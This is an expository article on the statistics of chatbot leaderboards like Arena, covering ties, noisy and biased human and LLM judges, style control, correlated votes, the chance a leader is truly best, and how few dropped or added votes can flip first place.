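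An operator who thinks easy prompts are hiding real differences can rank the models on harder ones. Arena has separate leaderboards for hard prompts, about a third of the total, and expert prompts, 5.5% of the total. It reports that expert prompts separate models more sharply. But with only 5.5% of the votes, margins of error are about 4.3 times as wide, so the gaps between models would have to grow by more than that factor to make the leader clearer.

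### When most comparisons are ties

Ties are a bigger problem when models give a label instead of a written answer. In the experiment with nine toxicity detectors described earlier, XGBoost came first despite having the lowest accuracy, because it was always fully confident. Levtsov and Ustalov removed that advantage by rounding every model's output to 0 or 1. Two models then tied whenever they gave the same label, which happened in 88% of comparisons.

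They concluded that Bradley-Terry rankings do poorly when many comparisons are ties, because the scores become hard to tell apart and need many more comparisons to settle. The gap between the best and worst models was nearly 400 rating points before rounding and only about 55 after. Only about 28 of the roughly 237 comparisons per pair were decisive.

Yet the order after rounding was much better. Its rank correlation with accuracy rose from −0.23 to 0.93, and XGBoost dropped from first to last. The reason is that with half-wins, A's expected score against B is

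1/2 + (A's accuracy − B's accuracy) / 2

because both models get the same credit whenever they are both right or both wrong. The 14-percentage-point difference in accuracy between the best and worst models thus becomes a score of 57%. The ties compressed the scale, but they did so correctly. Where labels exist, it is still simpler to compare accuracies directly.

The same rounding on a five-category sentiment test produced fewer ties, about two thirds of comparisons, but the ranking's correlation with accuracy was lower, at 0.69. The share of ties alone therefore doesn't determine how good the ranking is. In a third experiment, Levtsov and Ustalov added random ties to comparisons of text generators. Even when half of the comparisons were ties, the ranking had a correlation of 0.8 with the ranking by average score, though they note that such results depend on how close the models are and on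 the number of comparisons.

### Ties and the number of votes

In a direct comparison, only decisive votes can show which model is better. Counting a tie as half a win for each model doesn't change this, because it leaves the difference between their win totals unchanged. If a share t of all votes are ties, an operator who needs n decisive votes has to collect n/(1 − t) votes in total.

The table gives the total votes needed to detect a 10-point gap among decisive votes with 80% power. By the formula given earlier, this takes about 9,500 decisive votes. The last column assumes that the operator removes the tie button and that everyone who would have used it picks at random.

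| Share of ties | Votes needed with a tie button | Votes needed if undecided voters guess |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 9,500 | 9,500 |
| 20% | 11,900 | 14,800 |
| 30% | 13,600 | 19,400 |
| 40% | 15,800 | 26,400 |
| 88% | 79,000 | 660,000 |

The calculation changes for a gap taken from Arena's leaderboard, because counting ties as half-wins has already shrunk that gap. If 30% of votes are ties, a published gap of 10 points corresponds to about 14 points among decisive votes, and detecting it takes only about 6,600 votes, including ties. At the same tie rate, detecting the 7-point gap at the top of the November table would take about 13,500 direct votes instead of 19,300.

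### Forcing a choice

Removing the tie button makes every vote decisive, but a guess adds noise that a tie doesn't. Forcing a choice helps only if undecided voters slightly prefer the better model. If 30% of votes would otherwise be ties, forcing a choice reduces the number of votes needed when the forced votes favor the better model at least 46% as strongly as the unforced votes do. For a 10-point gap, the better model wins 51.4% of unforced votes, so it would have to win at least about 50.7% of forced ones.

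That is a weak requirement, and voters may well meet it when both answers are good and differ in small ways. They probably won't when the prompt has one short correct answer or when they haven't read the answers. A voter with no opinion about the content may also choose by something irrelevant, such as which answer is on the left or which is longer. Random placement cancels a preference for the left, but nothing comparable cancels a preference for length if one model always writes more.

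An operator could test this before deciding by removing the tie button for a random half of users and comparing the two groups' results for a pair of models with a known difference. Without such a test, allowing ties is safer. A skip button, like the one in Arena's newer battles, also lets undecided voters avoid guessing, but it hides how many found the answers equal unless the operator publishes the number of skips.

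A more detailed scale can capture faint preferences without forcing annotators to guess. In NVIDIA's evaluation tool for running private arenas, annotators can prefer either answer strongly or slightly, call a tie, mark both answers as bad, or skip the match. The operator can then check whether slight preferences agree with strong ones before giving them full weight. Recording "both are bad" separately from ties also lets the operator roughly estimate how often the models fail altogether, which a ranking based only on differences can't show.

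## Allowing for noisy and biased judges

Voters who guess add noise, which makes the difference between two models harder to detect but does not favour either one. An operator can overcome this noise by collecting more votes. A preference that most judges share, such as one for long answers, is a bias. It consistently favours the same model, so more votes only give a more precise estimate of the wrong result.

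### What noise costs

Suppose a share c of votes are coin flips and the rest follow the better model's true win chance, p. Its observed chance of winning is then

(1 − c)p + c/2

The distance from one half shrinks from p − 0.5 to (1 − c)(p − 0.5). The number of votes needed is inversely proportional to the square of that distance, so it grows by a factor of 1/(1 − c)².

| Share of coin flips | Factor | Votes to detect a 10-point gap |
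|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 | 9,500 |
| 10% | 1.23 | 11,700 |
| 20% | 1.56 | 14,800 |
| 50% | 4 | 38,000 |

The better model still wins more than half the votes, so noise alone can't reverse the order of two models once there are enough votes between them. The same holds for a full ranking if every pair has the same noise and the same number of votes. Each model's average win rate moves towards 50% by the same proportion, so the Bradley-Terry fit keeps the models in order but shows smaller gaps between them. If 20% of votes are coin flips, a 10-point lead looks like 8 points and a 400-point lead looks like 272.

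Noise that affects some pairs more than others can change the order. Suppose model A beats model B 52% of the time, B beats model C 75% of the time, and A beats C 76.5% of the time. These rates fit the Bradley-Terry formula and put A 14 points ahead of B. But suppose A and C both write very long answers, and 30% of the judges comparing them vote at random without reading. A's win rate against C falls to 68.5%. With equal votes per pair, A's average win rate is then 60.3% and B's is 61.5%, so the fit puts B first by 6 points. Collecting more votes in the same proportions won't correct the error, although the direct votes between A and B would still show A ahead.

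### What bias costs

Suppose model A is 5 points better than model B, but B writes longer answers and the judges' preference for length gives B an extra 10 points. B then appears 5 points better and wins 50.7% of the votes. B is ahead 68% of the time after 1,000 votes, 92% of the time after 10,000, and almost always after 100,000.

### Careless voters

Zhao, Rush and Goyal (2024), in *Challenges in Trustworthy Human Evaluation of Chatbots*, measured how noise affects rankings, using about 55,000 public Arena votes covering 64 models. They replaced some of the votes with random ones and tracked the ranks of three models. With 10% replaced, Mistral 7B fell from 36th place to 41st, Llama 2 13B rose from 39th to 34th, and Llama 2 7B stayed 21st.

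Random votes favour no model, so much of this movement is probably luck in a small dataset. The models have about 1,700 votes each on average, which gives a margin of error of about ±16 points, and the three test models together appear in less than 10% of the records. Llama 2 13B was two places below its original rank with 5% random votes and five places above it with 10%. None of the three was near the top, so the experiment is weak evidence about first place. (Removing a few well-chosen votes is another matter: *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences* (2025) changed top rankings by removing 0.003% of them.)

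Zhao and colleagues also simulated dishonest voters who always back one model. At a 10% share, these voters moved all three models up the ranking. Mistral 7B, for example, rose from 36th to 29th. Such votes are a bias because they all favor the same model.

Nobody knows how many Arena voters are careless, and it's hard to tell a careless vote from an unusual opinion. Zhao and colleagues asked four computer science students to rate answers to open-ended questions, with clear guidelines and unlimited time. The students' agreement, measured by Fleiss' kappa, ranged from −0.12 to 0.27, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Removing everyone who disagreed with the majority would therefore remove careful voters too. Zhao and colleagues suggest comparing each user's overall ranking of the models instead, because people who disagree about single answers tend to agree more about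 which models are better.

The operator can also mix in a few attention checks, which are battles with an obvious winner, and remove voters who get too many wrong. With five checks and one mistake allowed, someone who votes at random passes 19% of the time, and someone who gets each check right 95% of the time passes 98% of the time. This method assumes that people who are careless on real battles are also careless on the checks. It is impractical for visitors who vote only a few times, and Arena's early users averaged fewer than three votes each. Since September 2025, Arena has filtered out users with statistically anomalous voting patterns, which also requires enough votes from each user. Neither method corrects for tastes that voters share, since a careful voter who likes long answers can still pass every check.

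### Crowds, experts and language models

Language models are cheap judges. *Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis* (2026) compared three models with human votes on a dataset of 27,734 conversations. Each model agreed with the humans about 70% of the time, and the models agreed with one another about 80% of the time.

The judges may agree with each other more often than with people because they share a bias, or because the human votes are noisy. If the human votes were always right and the judges made independent mistakes, two judges who were each right 70% of the time would agree on only 58% of comparisons, so higher agreement would suggest a shared bias. But noisy human votes could produce nearly the same figures without one. Suppose a single person has a 75% chance of picking the answer that most people prefer, and a language model has a 90% chance. If their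 mistakes are independent, the model agrees with a person 70% of the time and with another such model 82% of the time. Collecting several human votes on the same pair of answers would help to separate the two explanations.

Human judges also differ by background. *Whose Gold?* (2026) found that crowd workers and experts often disagree about individual comparisons, but that this doesn't show up in small leaderboards, because two groups can disagree about many answers and still rank a handful of models in the same order. The three language-model judges in the study agreed with the crowd 2 to 4 percentage points more often than with the experts, so someone choosing a model for expert work can't assume that a language model is a good substitute for an expert judge.

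Arena has trained its own judge on millions of votes. It predicts human preferences 8–10% more accurately than GPT-5 and two Gemini 3 models. In a test on more than 40 models, it picked the better of two models over 90% of the time when the gap exceeded 10 points, and always when the gap exceeded 15. That is accurate enough to draw up a shortlist, but the top two models in both the September and November tables were closer than that. Because the judge learned from Arena's voters, it probably learned their biases too.

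### Position

In the comparison with 70% agreement, people chose the second answer almost exactly half the time. All three language models favoured it, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose it more than 60% of the time. The judges in *Whose Gold?* reversed their choice on 24% to 45% of items when the answers swapped places. *Ideation Arena* (2026), which compares research ideas written by language models, ran the same check on 11 judges. Ten kept their choice 71% to 93% of the time, but GPT-4o did so only 45% of the time, below the 50% expected from random choices.

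Showing the answers in random order turns a position preference into noise, because each model benefits equally often. The noise can still be expensive. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *OSCAR*, worked out how much. Let D be the chance that a judge picks the first of two equally good answers minus the chance that it picks the second. With random order, the apparent gap between two close models shrinks by a factor of about

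1 − D²

A judge that picks the first answer 90% of the time has a D of 0.8, so a 10-point gap looks like 3.6 points. Detecting that gap takes 7.7 times as many judgements as with an unbiased judge. If the operator has every pair of answers judged in both orders and averages the results, the position effects cancel within each pair and the factor falls to about 2.8. Adding a position term to the fit lowers the factor by about the same amount. These figures assume that errors in the two orders are independent.

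Swapping restores most of the lost precision but not the size of the gap, which remains 3.6 points after averaging. With only one judge, this doesn't affect the order of the models, but it matters when an operator uses the gaps to decide which of several judges to trust.

Repeating a judgement with the answers in the same order averages out the randomness in one judge's verdicts, but a judge that prefers whichever answer comes first will usually prefer it again.

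### Length and style

In *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?*, Xu, Zeng and colleagues (2026) tested whether judges reward length itself. They built sets of 30 answers from true and false statements, so they knew which five were best. They wrote some answers tersely and added empty but authoritative-sounding phrases to others. As a judge, Llama 3.1 8B found only half of the best five on average, and more comparisons didn't help. GPT-4o-mini preferred the elaborate version in every pair with equal content. Obvious filler had the opposite effect, so the judges favored apparent substance more than length. Among the fifteen judges, the bias was strong in several cheap models and absent in the frontier ones.

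Human voters have similar tastes. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) introduced Arena's correction, called style control, which adds terms for style to the Bradley-Terry regression:

log-odds of A beating B = α − β + w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + w₃z₃ + w₄z₄

The four z's measure differences in length and in the number of headers, bold passages and lists. For length, z is a normalized version of

(length of A − length of B) / (length of A + length of B)

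which is 0.02 for answers of 520 and 500 tokens (pieces of words) but 0.33 for answers of 40 and 20. The fit estimates the weights w together with the models' scores, much as a sports model estimates home advantage.

Length had the largest weight, 0.249, compared with 0.019 to 0.031 for the other three features. If the normalization uses standard deviations, as is usual, a length advantage of one standard deviation corresponded to about 43 rating points. When length was left out of the fit, the weight on lists rose from 0.031 to 0.111, because longer answers tend to contain more lists. The weight on one feature can therefore include part of the effect of another that was left out.

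| Model, August 2024 | Ordinary rank | Rank with style control |
|---|---|---|
| chatgpt-4o-latest | 1 | 1 |
| gpt-4o-mini | 6 | 11 |
| grok-2-mini | 6 | 18 |
| claude-3-opus | 16 | 10 |

First place didn't change overall, but on hard prompts Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose from second to joint first.

Style control assumes that a longer answer isn't also a better one. If a model writes more because it explains each step of its reasoning, the correction removes some of the credit it earned for real quality. LMSYS acknowledged this and planned randomized trials to separate the effect of length from the effect of quality.

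The correction also works only if each model's answers vary in length. Xu, Zeng and colleagues proved that votes alone can't separate a model's quality from judges' taste for a trait that never varies in its answers. In the earlier example, suppose B's answers were always longer than A's by the same amount. We would then expect the same votes whether A is 5 points better and B's extra length is worth 10 points, or B is 5 points better and length is worth nothing. Any corrected score then comes from an assumption the analyst has added to the fit, usually that quality and length are unrelated. In the researchers' experiments, this assumption raised Llama 3.1 8B's success rate from 50% to 82% because they had built the answers to satisfy it. On two other datasets, where quality and length were correlated, the correction made results worse.

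Xu, Zeng and colleagues propose two solutions. An operator can collect a few trusted labels and apply the correction only if it improves agreement with them. With ten or more labels, no harmful correction passed this test in 6,000 decisions. Alternatively, the operator can show judges a short and a long version of the same content, which directly measures their preference for length. This is easy with stored answers but hard on a live platform, where someone would have to rewrite the answers without changing their content.

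Tastes can also differ between tasks. In August 2025, Arena went back to ordinary Bradley-Terry scores as the default for its search leaderboard after noticing that style had different effects there. A regression can also correct only for the variables it includes. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) had three language models grade pairs of answers from Arena and other preference data, and all three rated the preferred answers as more agreeable than the rejected ones. If voters reward a model for agreeing with them, terms for length and formatting won't remove that advantage.

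### Judges that prefer their own answers

*The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) tested whether language models favour their own answers when they judge answers to medical questions. Every judge ranked its own answer more favourably than outside judges ranked the same answer, so the quality of the answer alone can't explain the difference. Hiding the models' names gives little protection against this bias, since the effect fell by about 8% when the researchers revealed the names.

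Researchers disagree about how much of this self-preference is favouritism. A judge tends to be unsure about the hard questions it answers wrongly, so it may pick its own wrong answer out of confusion. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) allowed for this by comparing each judge with others of similar ability. On MATH500, a mathematics test, the adjustment removed almost 99% of the measured self-preference. On the MMLU exam, 7 of the 11 models still had a significant preference for their own answers. Some self-preference therefore seems real, but unadjusted figures exaggerate it.

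Judges may also favour other models from their own family. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) stresses that measuring this bias also requires adjusting for answer quality. Liu and colleagues add a term for family bias to the fit and show when it fails. If all the judges and contestants come from two companies, a real difference in quality can look exactly like two judges each favouring their own company's models. Adding a judge from a third company makes it possible to tell these apart. For a contest over first place, the safest choice is to use only judges whose makers have no model among the contenders.

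### Estimating each judge's reliability

Instead of removing poor judges, an operator can give them less weight. Crowd-BT, a 2013 method for crowd workers, gives each judge an honesty parameter h. With P for the Bradley-Terry chance that A beats B, the judge picks A with probability

hP + (1 − h)(1 − P)

An h of 1 means a normal judge, 0.5 a coin flipper, and 0 someone who reverses every vote. Xu, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *A Judge-Aware Ranking Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models without Ground Truth*, argue that language models rarely behave like this. They differ more in how well they notice small differences. Their framework gives each judge a sensitivity g:

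P(judge prefers A) = 1 / (1 + e^−g(α − β))

The two formulas can agree about close models and still disagree about distant ones.

| True lead in points | Normal judge | Crowd-BT judge, h = 0.75 | Judge with sensitivity 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 51.4% | 50.7% | 50.7% |
| 400 | 90.9% | 70.5% | 76.0% |
| 800 | 99.0% | 74.5% | 90.9% |

The Crowd-BT judge makes mistakes even when the answer is obvious, as a careless person might, whereas a judge with low sensitivity mostly needs a larger difference in quality to choose correctly.

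Both methods estimate the judges' reliability and the models' quality together, without using any correct answers. They give more weight to judges whose votes fit the common ranking well. In simulations by Xu, Tan and colleagues, ignoring differences between judges biased the scores, and adding data narrowed the intervals around those scores without removing the bias.

The evidence from real comparisons is encouraging but thinner. With ten language models judging Arena conversations, the new method moved GPT-4 from third place to first, which matched general opinion at the time. But GPT-4 led the runner-up by only 0.728 to 0.725, with a margin of error of about 0.21 on each score. A stronger result is that the whole ranking's correlation with a ranking based on human votes rose from 0.970 to 0.996.

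A judge with low measured sensitivity may still judge well. By the 1 − D² formula, a strong position preference makes a judge look insensitive even when the operator has balanced the order. Liu and colleagues reanalysed the same data with terms for each judge's position, length and family biases. On one dataset, the judge Mixtral 8x7B rose from 19th to 15th of 20 in sensitivity. On the benchmark MT-Bench, the fit without a position term ranked Claude v1 first, while the full fit ranked GPT-4 first, as the human votes did. In simulations with these biases built in, their method found the best of eight models in 96 of 100 runs. Correcting only for length, the best single correction for ranking, found it in 12.

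All these methods assume that the judges' remaining errors are independent, so they can't detect a bias that every judge shares. Xu, Tan and colleagues point out that a judge's sensitivity measures how closely it agrees with the fitted ranking, not whether it is right. If six of eight judges prefer long answers, the fitted ranking may reflect that preference, and the other two judges may get less weight. A reliability model therefore helps with independent errors, but it needs a sample of trusted labels to guard against a shared bias.

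### Votes that aren't independent

Repeat votes from one person carry less information, as noted earlier, but the usual intervals treat 10,000 votes from 20 experts like 10,000 votes from 10,000 people. If each judge casts m votes on the same two models, and the correlation between two votes from one judge is ρ, the variance grows by a factor of

1 + (m − 1)ρ

If 20 experts cast 500 votes each and the correlation is only 0.02, the factor is about 11, so the 10,000 votes are equivalent to about 910 independent ones. More votes from the same experts would hardly help, because their total can't exceed the equivalent of 20/0.02 = 1,000 independent votes. Forty experts with 250 votes each would provide the equivalent of about 1,670. Detecting a 10-point gap takes 9,500 independent votes, so it requires at least 190 experts. By the same calculation, a single language model could never provide more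 than the equivalent of 50 independent votes as evidence of what judges in general prefer.

Adding more language models as judges helps only if they differ. *LLMAdBench* (2026), which used eight models to judge advertising in chatbot answers, cautions that more judges don't necessarily add independent measurements.

Votes on the same prompt are also related, because the judges may be reading the same two answers. Arena limits one form of this by keeping only some of the votes on its most frequently repeated prompts, which removes about a tenth of all votes. Evaluators who give every prompt to a whole panel need to adjust the intervals. For a direct comparison of two models, the calculation takes four steps:

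1. Subtract A's overall share of wins from each vote, counting a win for A as 1 and a loss as 0.
2. Add up these differences within each prompt.
3. Square the totals and add the squares together.
4. Take the square root and divide by the number of votes, which gives the standard error.

Suppose ten judges vote on each of 100 prompts and A wins 55% of the 1,000 votes. If all ten judges always agree, there are only 100 separate results. A averages 5.5 votes per prompt, so its vote count is 4.5 above average on each of the 55 prompts it won and 5.5 below average on each of the other 45. The standard error is then 5.0 percentage points, and the interval runs from 45% to 65%. Treating the votes as independent would give a standard error of only 1.6 points and an interval of 52% to 58%, which would make A seem clearly better.

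The same method works for votes grouped by judge, and a more general version covers the full Bradley-Terry fit. The method needs many groups, so it is unreliable with a panel of five judges. In simulations by Liu and colleagues, 95% intervals grouped by prompt contained the true value 94% to 95% of the time, while intervals that treated the votes as independent did so 83% to 84% of the time. Grouping corrects only the width of an interval. When the fit left out the judges' biases, grouped intervals contained the true value 55% of the time with 1,000 judgements and 36% of the time with 10,000.

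## Testing whether first place holds up

In the September 2026 table, claude-fable-5 was first with 1507 ±5 and claude-opus-4-6-high was second with 1505 ±4. The interval for the difference runs from about −4 to +8 points, so the votes don't establish which model is better. A buyer who has to pick one can still use the published figures to estimate how likely it is that the leader is better.

### The chance that the leader is best

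The calculation needs two assumptions. The errors in the two scores are independent, and every score was equally plausible before anyone voted (a flat prior). A 95% margin is 1.96 standard errors, so the standard errors are 5/1.96 = 2.55 points and 4/1.96 = 2.04 points. The standard error of the difference is

√(2.55² + 2.04²) = 3.27

The 2-point lead is therefore 2/3.27 = 0.61 standard errors above zero. A normal distribution has 73% of its area below that point, so there is about a 73% chance that claude-fable-5 is truly ahead of claude-opus-4-6-high.

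Small changes to the calculation move this figure by several points.

| Change | Chance that claude-fable-5 is better |
|---|---|
| None | 73% |
| The lead before rounding was 1 point | 62% |
| The lead before rounding was 3 points | 82% |
| Both scores share an error of ±3 points, which cancels | 79% |
| True gaps between leaders typically have a standard deviation of 5 points | 70% |

The last row replaces the flat prior with a more realistic one. Leading models tend to be close together, so part of any observed lead is probably luck.

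The chance that claude-fable-5 was the best of all is lower, because it also has to beat the models below second place. Claude-fable-5.1-max scored 1504 ±11, and the same calculation gives claude-fable-5 a 69% chance of being better than that model. Claude-fable-5 has a 54% chance of being better than both. (Multiplying 73% by 69% would give 50%, but both comparisons include the error in claude-fable-5's score, so they tend to be right or wrong together.) Claude-fable-5.1-max has a 28% chance of being the best of the three, while the runner-up, claude-opus-4-6-high, has only 18%, because claude-fable-5.1-max's score is based on 2,906 votes and could easily be 10 points too low. Including the rest of the table lowers all three chances a little.

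More votes didn't settle which of the three models was best. By 18 November, claude-fable-5 had 45,469 votes, up from 27,189, and Arena listed the three models at 1504 ±4, 1503 ±3 and 1502 ±5. The chance that claude-fable-5 was better than claude-opus-4-6-high had fallen to 65%, and its chance of being the best of the three was still 54%. By then newer models had overtaken all three. The new leader, Gemini 4 Carbon, had a 76% chance of being better than the runner-up and almost the same chance of being the best overall, since the third model was 15 points behind.

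For a full table, simulation is easier than algebra. The operator draws a random value for every score from the fitted joint distribution, notes which model is highest, and repeats this 10,000 times. The share of draws in which a model comes first estimates its chance of being best. Outsiders have to assume that the errors are independent because Arena publishes only separate margins, but the operator can avoid that assumption by using the joint distribution.

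### What the rank spread covers

Arena used to let models share a rank. In October 2025, LMArena's *Leaderboard Overview* had four models at rank 1, with scores from 1451 down to 1441. Arena now gives every model its own rank, in order of score, and shows the uncertainty separately as a rank spread. The ends of the spread for a model M are

best rank = 1 + number of models whose lower end is above M's upper end

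worst rank = 1 + number of other models whose upper end is above M's lower end

The top of the table on 18 November shows how this works.

| Model | Score | Interval | Rank spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 1526 ±10 | 1516–1536 | 1–3 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 1522 ±5 | 1517–1527 | 1–3 |
| Muse Wonder | 1511 ±6 | 1505–1517 | 1–8 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 1507 ±6 | 1501–1513 | 3–10 |

Gemini 4 Carbon's interval runs from 1516 to 1536. No other model's interval starts above 1536, so its best rank is 1. Two other models have intervals that reach above 1516, so its worst rank is 3.

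Arena counts two models as tied if their rank spreads overlap, which is a very loose test. Gemini 4 Carbon and Claude Opus 5.5 count as tied because both spreads include rank 3, even though their intervals don't touch and the chance that Gemini 4 Carbon is better is above 99.9%. By the same definition, the leader was tied with seven models, the lowest of which was 25 points behind.

Requiring that two models' intervals not overlap is also stricter than necessary. If each model has a margin of ±5 points, the intervals overlap until the gap reaches 10 points, but a gap of 7.1 points is significant because the margin on the difference is √(5² + 5²), or about 7.07. Two equally good models with equal margins will have intervals that don't overlap only about 0.6% of the time, instead of 5%.

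The intervals are too narrow, however, to support the ranking as a whole. Each has a 95% chance of containing its model's true score, so in a table of 427 models about 21 intervals will miss. If the errors are independent, there is only a 60% chance that all of the top ten intervals are right. To have 95% confidence in every interval at once, an operator can divide the 5% error rate by 427, which makes each margin about twice as wide. Gemini 4 Carbon's ±10 would become ±20, and its rank spread would run from 1 to about 10. The published spreads use the narrower intervals, so they don't provide 95% confidence that every model's true rank lies within its spread.

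### Searching for the votes that decide first place

An interval describes how much a score would vary if Arena collected a new random sample of votes. In *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*, Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025) instead look for the smallest set of existing votes whose removal changes the leader. They can't try every set, because their main dataset has 57,477 votes from Chatbot Arena and there are 1.65 billion ways to remove just two of them.

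They instead estimate each vote's influence from the full fit. The idea is easiest to see for one model, A, whose opponents have known strengths. Let y be 1 if A won a vote and 0 if it lost, let p be the chance of winning that the fit gave A, and let I be the total information in A's votes. Dropping the vote changes A's log-strength by about

(p − y) / I

An expected result therefore has little influence and an upset has a lot. In the full Bradley-Terry fit, a matrix replaces I, because dropping a vote also changes the opponents' scores and, through them, the scores of all the other models. The same formula covers other changes, such as reversing a vote. The effects below are in rating points, for a model with 10,000 votes, mostly against evenly matched opponents.

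| Change to one vote | Opponent of equal strength | Opponent it beats 90% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Drop a win | −0.035 | −0.007 |
| Drop a loss | +0.035 | +0.063 |
| Add a loss | −0.035 | −0.063 |
| Turn a win into a loss | −0.069 | −0.069 |

The search for a new leader then takes four steps:

1. Fit the Bradley-Terry model to all the votes, and start with the leader and its closest rival.
2. Calculate how much each vote in the dataset supports the leader's advantage over that rival. Votes that involve neither model also count.
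3. Drop the votes with the most support, up to a set share of the total, and fit the model again from scratch.
4. If the order has reversed, stop. Otherwise, try the next closest rival.

The refit matters because the influence formula is an approximation whose errors grow as more votes are dropped. Huang and colleagues confirmed every reversal they report with an exact fit. The search can still miss a smaller set of votes whose removal would cause the reversal, so the true minimum may be lower than the number they found. The check took less than three minutes on a laptop for about 50,000 votes.

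Dropping just two of the 57,477 Chatbot Arena votes changed which model ranked first. Both were losses by the second-place model, GPT-4-1106-preview, one to Vicuna 13B, ranked 43rd, and the other to StripedHyena Nous 7B, ranked 45th. Without them, it moved ahead of GPT-4-0125-preview. Dropping three votes changed which models were in the top five. For the human votes from MT-bench, however, 92 of 3,355 had to be dropped before Claude v1 replaced GPT-4 in first place. MT-bench has 80 carefully written questions, six models and expert judges.

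Huang and colleagues had GPT-5.1 assess the two Chatbot Arena votes, and it classified both as unlike what a typical user would prefer. An operator can use the method this way to find votes worth reading. But a strong model should occasionally lose to a weak one, and deleting a vote because it looks odd would bias the ranking towards what the person deleting it already believes.

### Dropping, flipping and adding votes

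Oyarhoseini, Lin and Karimi (2026), in *A Unified Perturbation Framework for Analyzing Leaderboard Stability and Manipulation*, extended the search to flipped votes, added votes and removed models. Like Huang and colleagues, they rank possible changes by influence and confirm the result with a refit. The table gives the number of changes each search needed to replace the leader. In the last column, the search could choose both the pair of models and the outcome for each added vote, and could add votes equal to at most 5% of the dataset.

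| Data | Votes | Drops, Huang and colleagues | Drops, Oyarhoseini and colleagues | Flips | Additions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena, human votes | 57,477 | 2 | 5 | 3 | 9 |
| Chatbot Arena, language-model judges | 49,938 | 9 | 9 | 6 | 21 |
| NBA basketball games | 109,892 | 17 | 24 | 15 | 55 |
| WebDev Arena | 10,501 | 18 | 179 | 12 | None found |
| Vision Arena | about 29,850 | 28 | 50 | 25 | None found |
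| MT-bench, human votes | 3,355 | 92 | 92 | 46 | None found |

On MT-bench and Vision Arena, flipping one vote had the same effect as dropping exactly two, as the formula predicts for evenly matched opponents. The two columns of drops differ, in one case by a factor of ten. This may be because the votes were prepared differently in each paper, but this kind of search can also miss the smallest set of votes that changes first place, so the counts are safest read as upper limits.

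Adding nine comparisons would have changed the leader on Chatbot Arena, even when the search could choose only which pair of models to compare and the higher-scoring model always won. These would have been ordinary results, such as the runner-up beating weaker models. People can also change ranks by deliberately injecting votes.

All these counts ignore the scores' margins of error. Oyarhoseini and colleagues also used a stricter criterion, under which the lower of two neighbouring models must overtake the other by enough that its whole uncertainty interval lies above the other's. This took 13 times as many changes on average. They made this comparison at only one chosen boundary in each dataset, never the one between first and second place. For the Chatbot Arena votes, they chose ranks 22 and 23, where the number of dropped votes needed rose from 2 to 19. Dropping 19 votes can open such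 a wide gap only if at least one of the two models has no more than a few hundred votes, so the order of these two was probably easy to reverse.

### Why close races flip so easily

A worst-case test can give an alarming result when nothing is wrong with the data. Suppose A beats B by 5,100 votes to 4,900. A's share is two standard errors above one half, which passes the usual significance test. Yet removing 201 of A's wins, about 2% of the votes, puts B ahead. If A wins by 501,000 votes to 499,000, the lead is again two standard errors, but removing about 0.2% of the votes is enough. The percentage needed to change the winner is smaller in the larger dataset, although the evidence for A is equally strong in both.

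The number of dropped votes is more informative than the percentage, and is best judged against the square root of the total number of votes. With 10,000 votes between two models, dropping 100 wins moves the result by one standard error. This rule is only approximate for a model on a leaderboard, because upsets affect its score more than expected results do.

By this measure, the two GPT-4 versions on Chatbot Arena were effectively tied. Models there have about 1,800 votes each on average, and GPT-4-1106-preview had the most. Dropping two upsets could therefore change its score by about a point at most, and the gap between the two versions was smaller than that. The margin of error on either score was many times larger, so the intervals already showed that the order was uncertain. On MT-bench, each model has about 1,100 votes, so dropping 92 well-chosen votes corresponds to overturning a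 lead of very roughly 30 to 60 points, or two to four standard errors.

Huang and colleagues suggest that MT-bench is more robust because of its expert judges and carefully designed questions. That may be part of the reason, but GPT-4's larger lead could explain the difference on its own, since they report that sensitivity depends on the gap between scores. NBA games have no careless voters or vague prompts, yet 17 of 109,892 results decided which team came first, which also suggests that judging quality isn't the whole explanation. Rankings based on human judges were not consistently more or less sensitive than those based on language-model judges. Huang and colleagues recommend asking voters how confident they are, filtering out uninformative prompts and sending specialised ones to qualified people. These are sensible ways to get more information from each vote, but they can't separate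 two equally good models.

Erasing claude-fable-5's 2-point lead in September would have required removing about 160 of its wins over evenly matched opponents, out of 27,189 votes. One standard error in its own score corresponds to about 165 such wins, the square root of 27,189. The lead is therefore about one standard error, and less when the runner-up's error is included.

A worst-case test is also a poor guide to the effect of ordinary noise. When Oyarhoseini and colleagues flipped the 30 Chatbot Arena votes with the most influence on the whole ranking, about 15 of the 2,016 pairs of models changed order. Flipping 30 random votes changed almost nothing. The test is most useful when a lead looks safe based on its interval but depends on a few votes, for instance because they came from one user, one prompt or one sparsely compared part of the schedule.

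### Removing a model

Companies withdraw models and platforms retire them, so Oyarhoseini and colleagues also removed the most influential model from each dataset, together with all its votes. In the Chatbot Arena data, the removal deleted 6.2% of the votes. It changed the ranks of 28 other models, one by ten places, and changed five places in the top ten. On MT-bench, the removal deleted 30% of the votes but changed no other model's rank. Models with many different opponents tended to have the largest effect when removed.

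If the Bradley-Terry model were exactly right, removing a competitor would make the scores somewhat less precise but wouldn't favour anyone. Large movements in the ranking can therefore come from poor fit or from noise among many near-ties, and the experiment doesn't separate the two. The experiment is also harsher than Arena's practice of keeping a retired model's old votes in the calculation. An auditor can still use the idea by refitting the table without each model in turn. If the leader changes when one weak model is removed, first place depends on how the leaders did against that model.

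### Choosing the best of several variants

A company that submits several variants of a model has more chances of getting a high score by luck. Suppose it submits ten equally good variants, and each gets 1,000 votes against evenly matched opponents. The standard error of each score is 347/√1,000, or 11 points. The highest of ten normally distributed values is on average 1.54 standard errors above their mean, so the top variant scores on average about 17 points above its true strength. If the company releases that variant and withdraws the rest, the public sees only the inflated score.

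| Equally good variants | 1,000 votes each | 3,000 votes each | 10,000 votes each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | +6 | +4 | +2 |
| 5 | +13 | +7 | +4 |
| 10 | +17 | +10 | +5 |
| 27 | +22 | +13 | +7 |
| 50 | +25 | +14 | +8 |

The published interval doesn't account for this, because its formula assumes the company tried only one variant. On 18 November, only 4 points separated the top two models, so most of these amounts could have decided first place.

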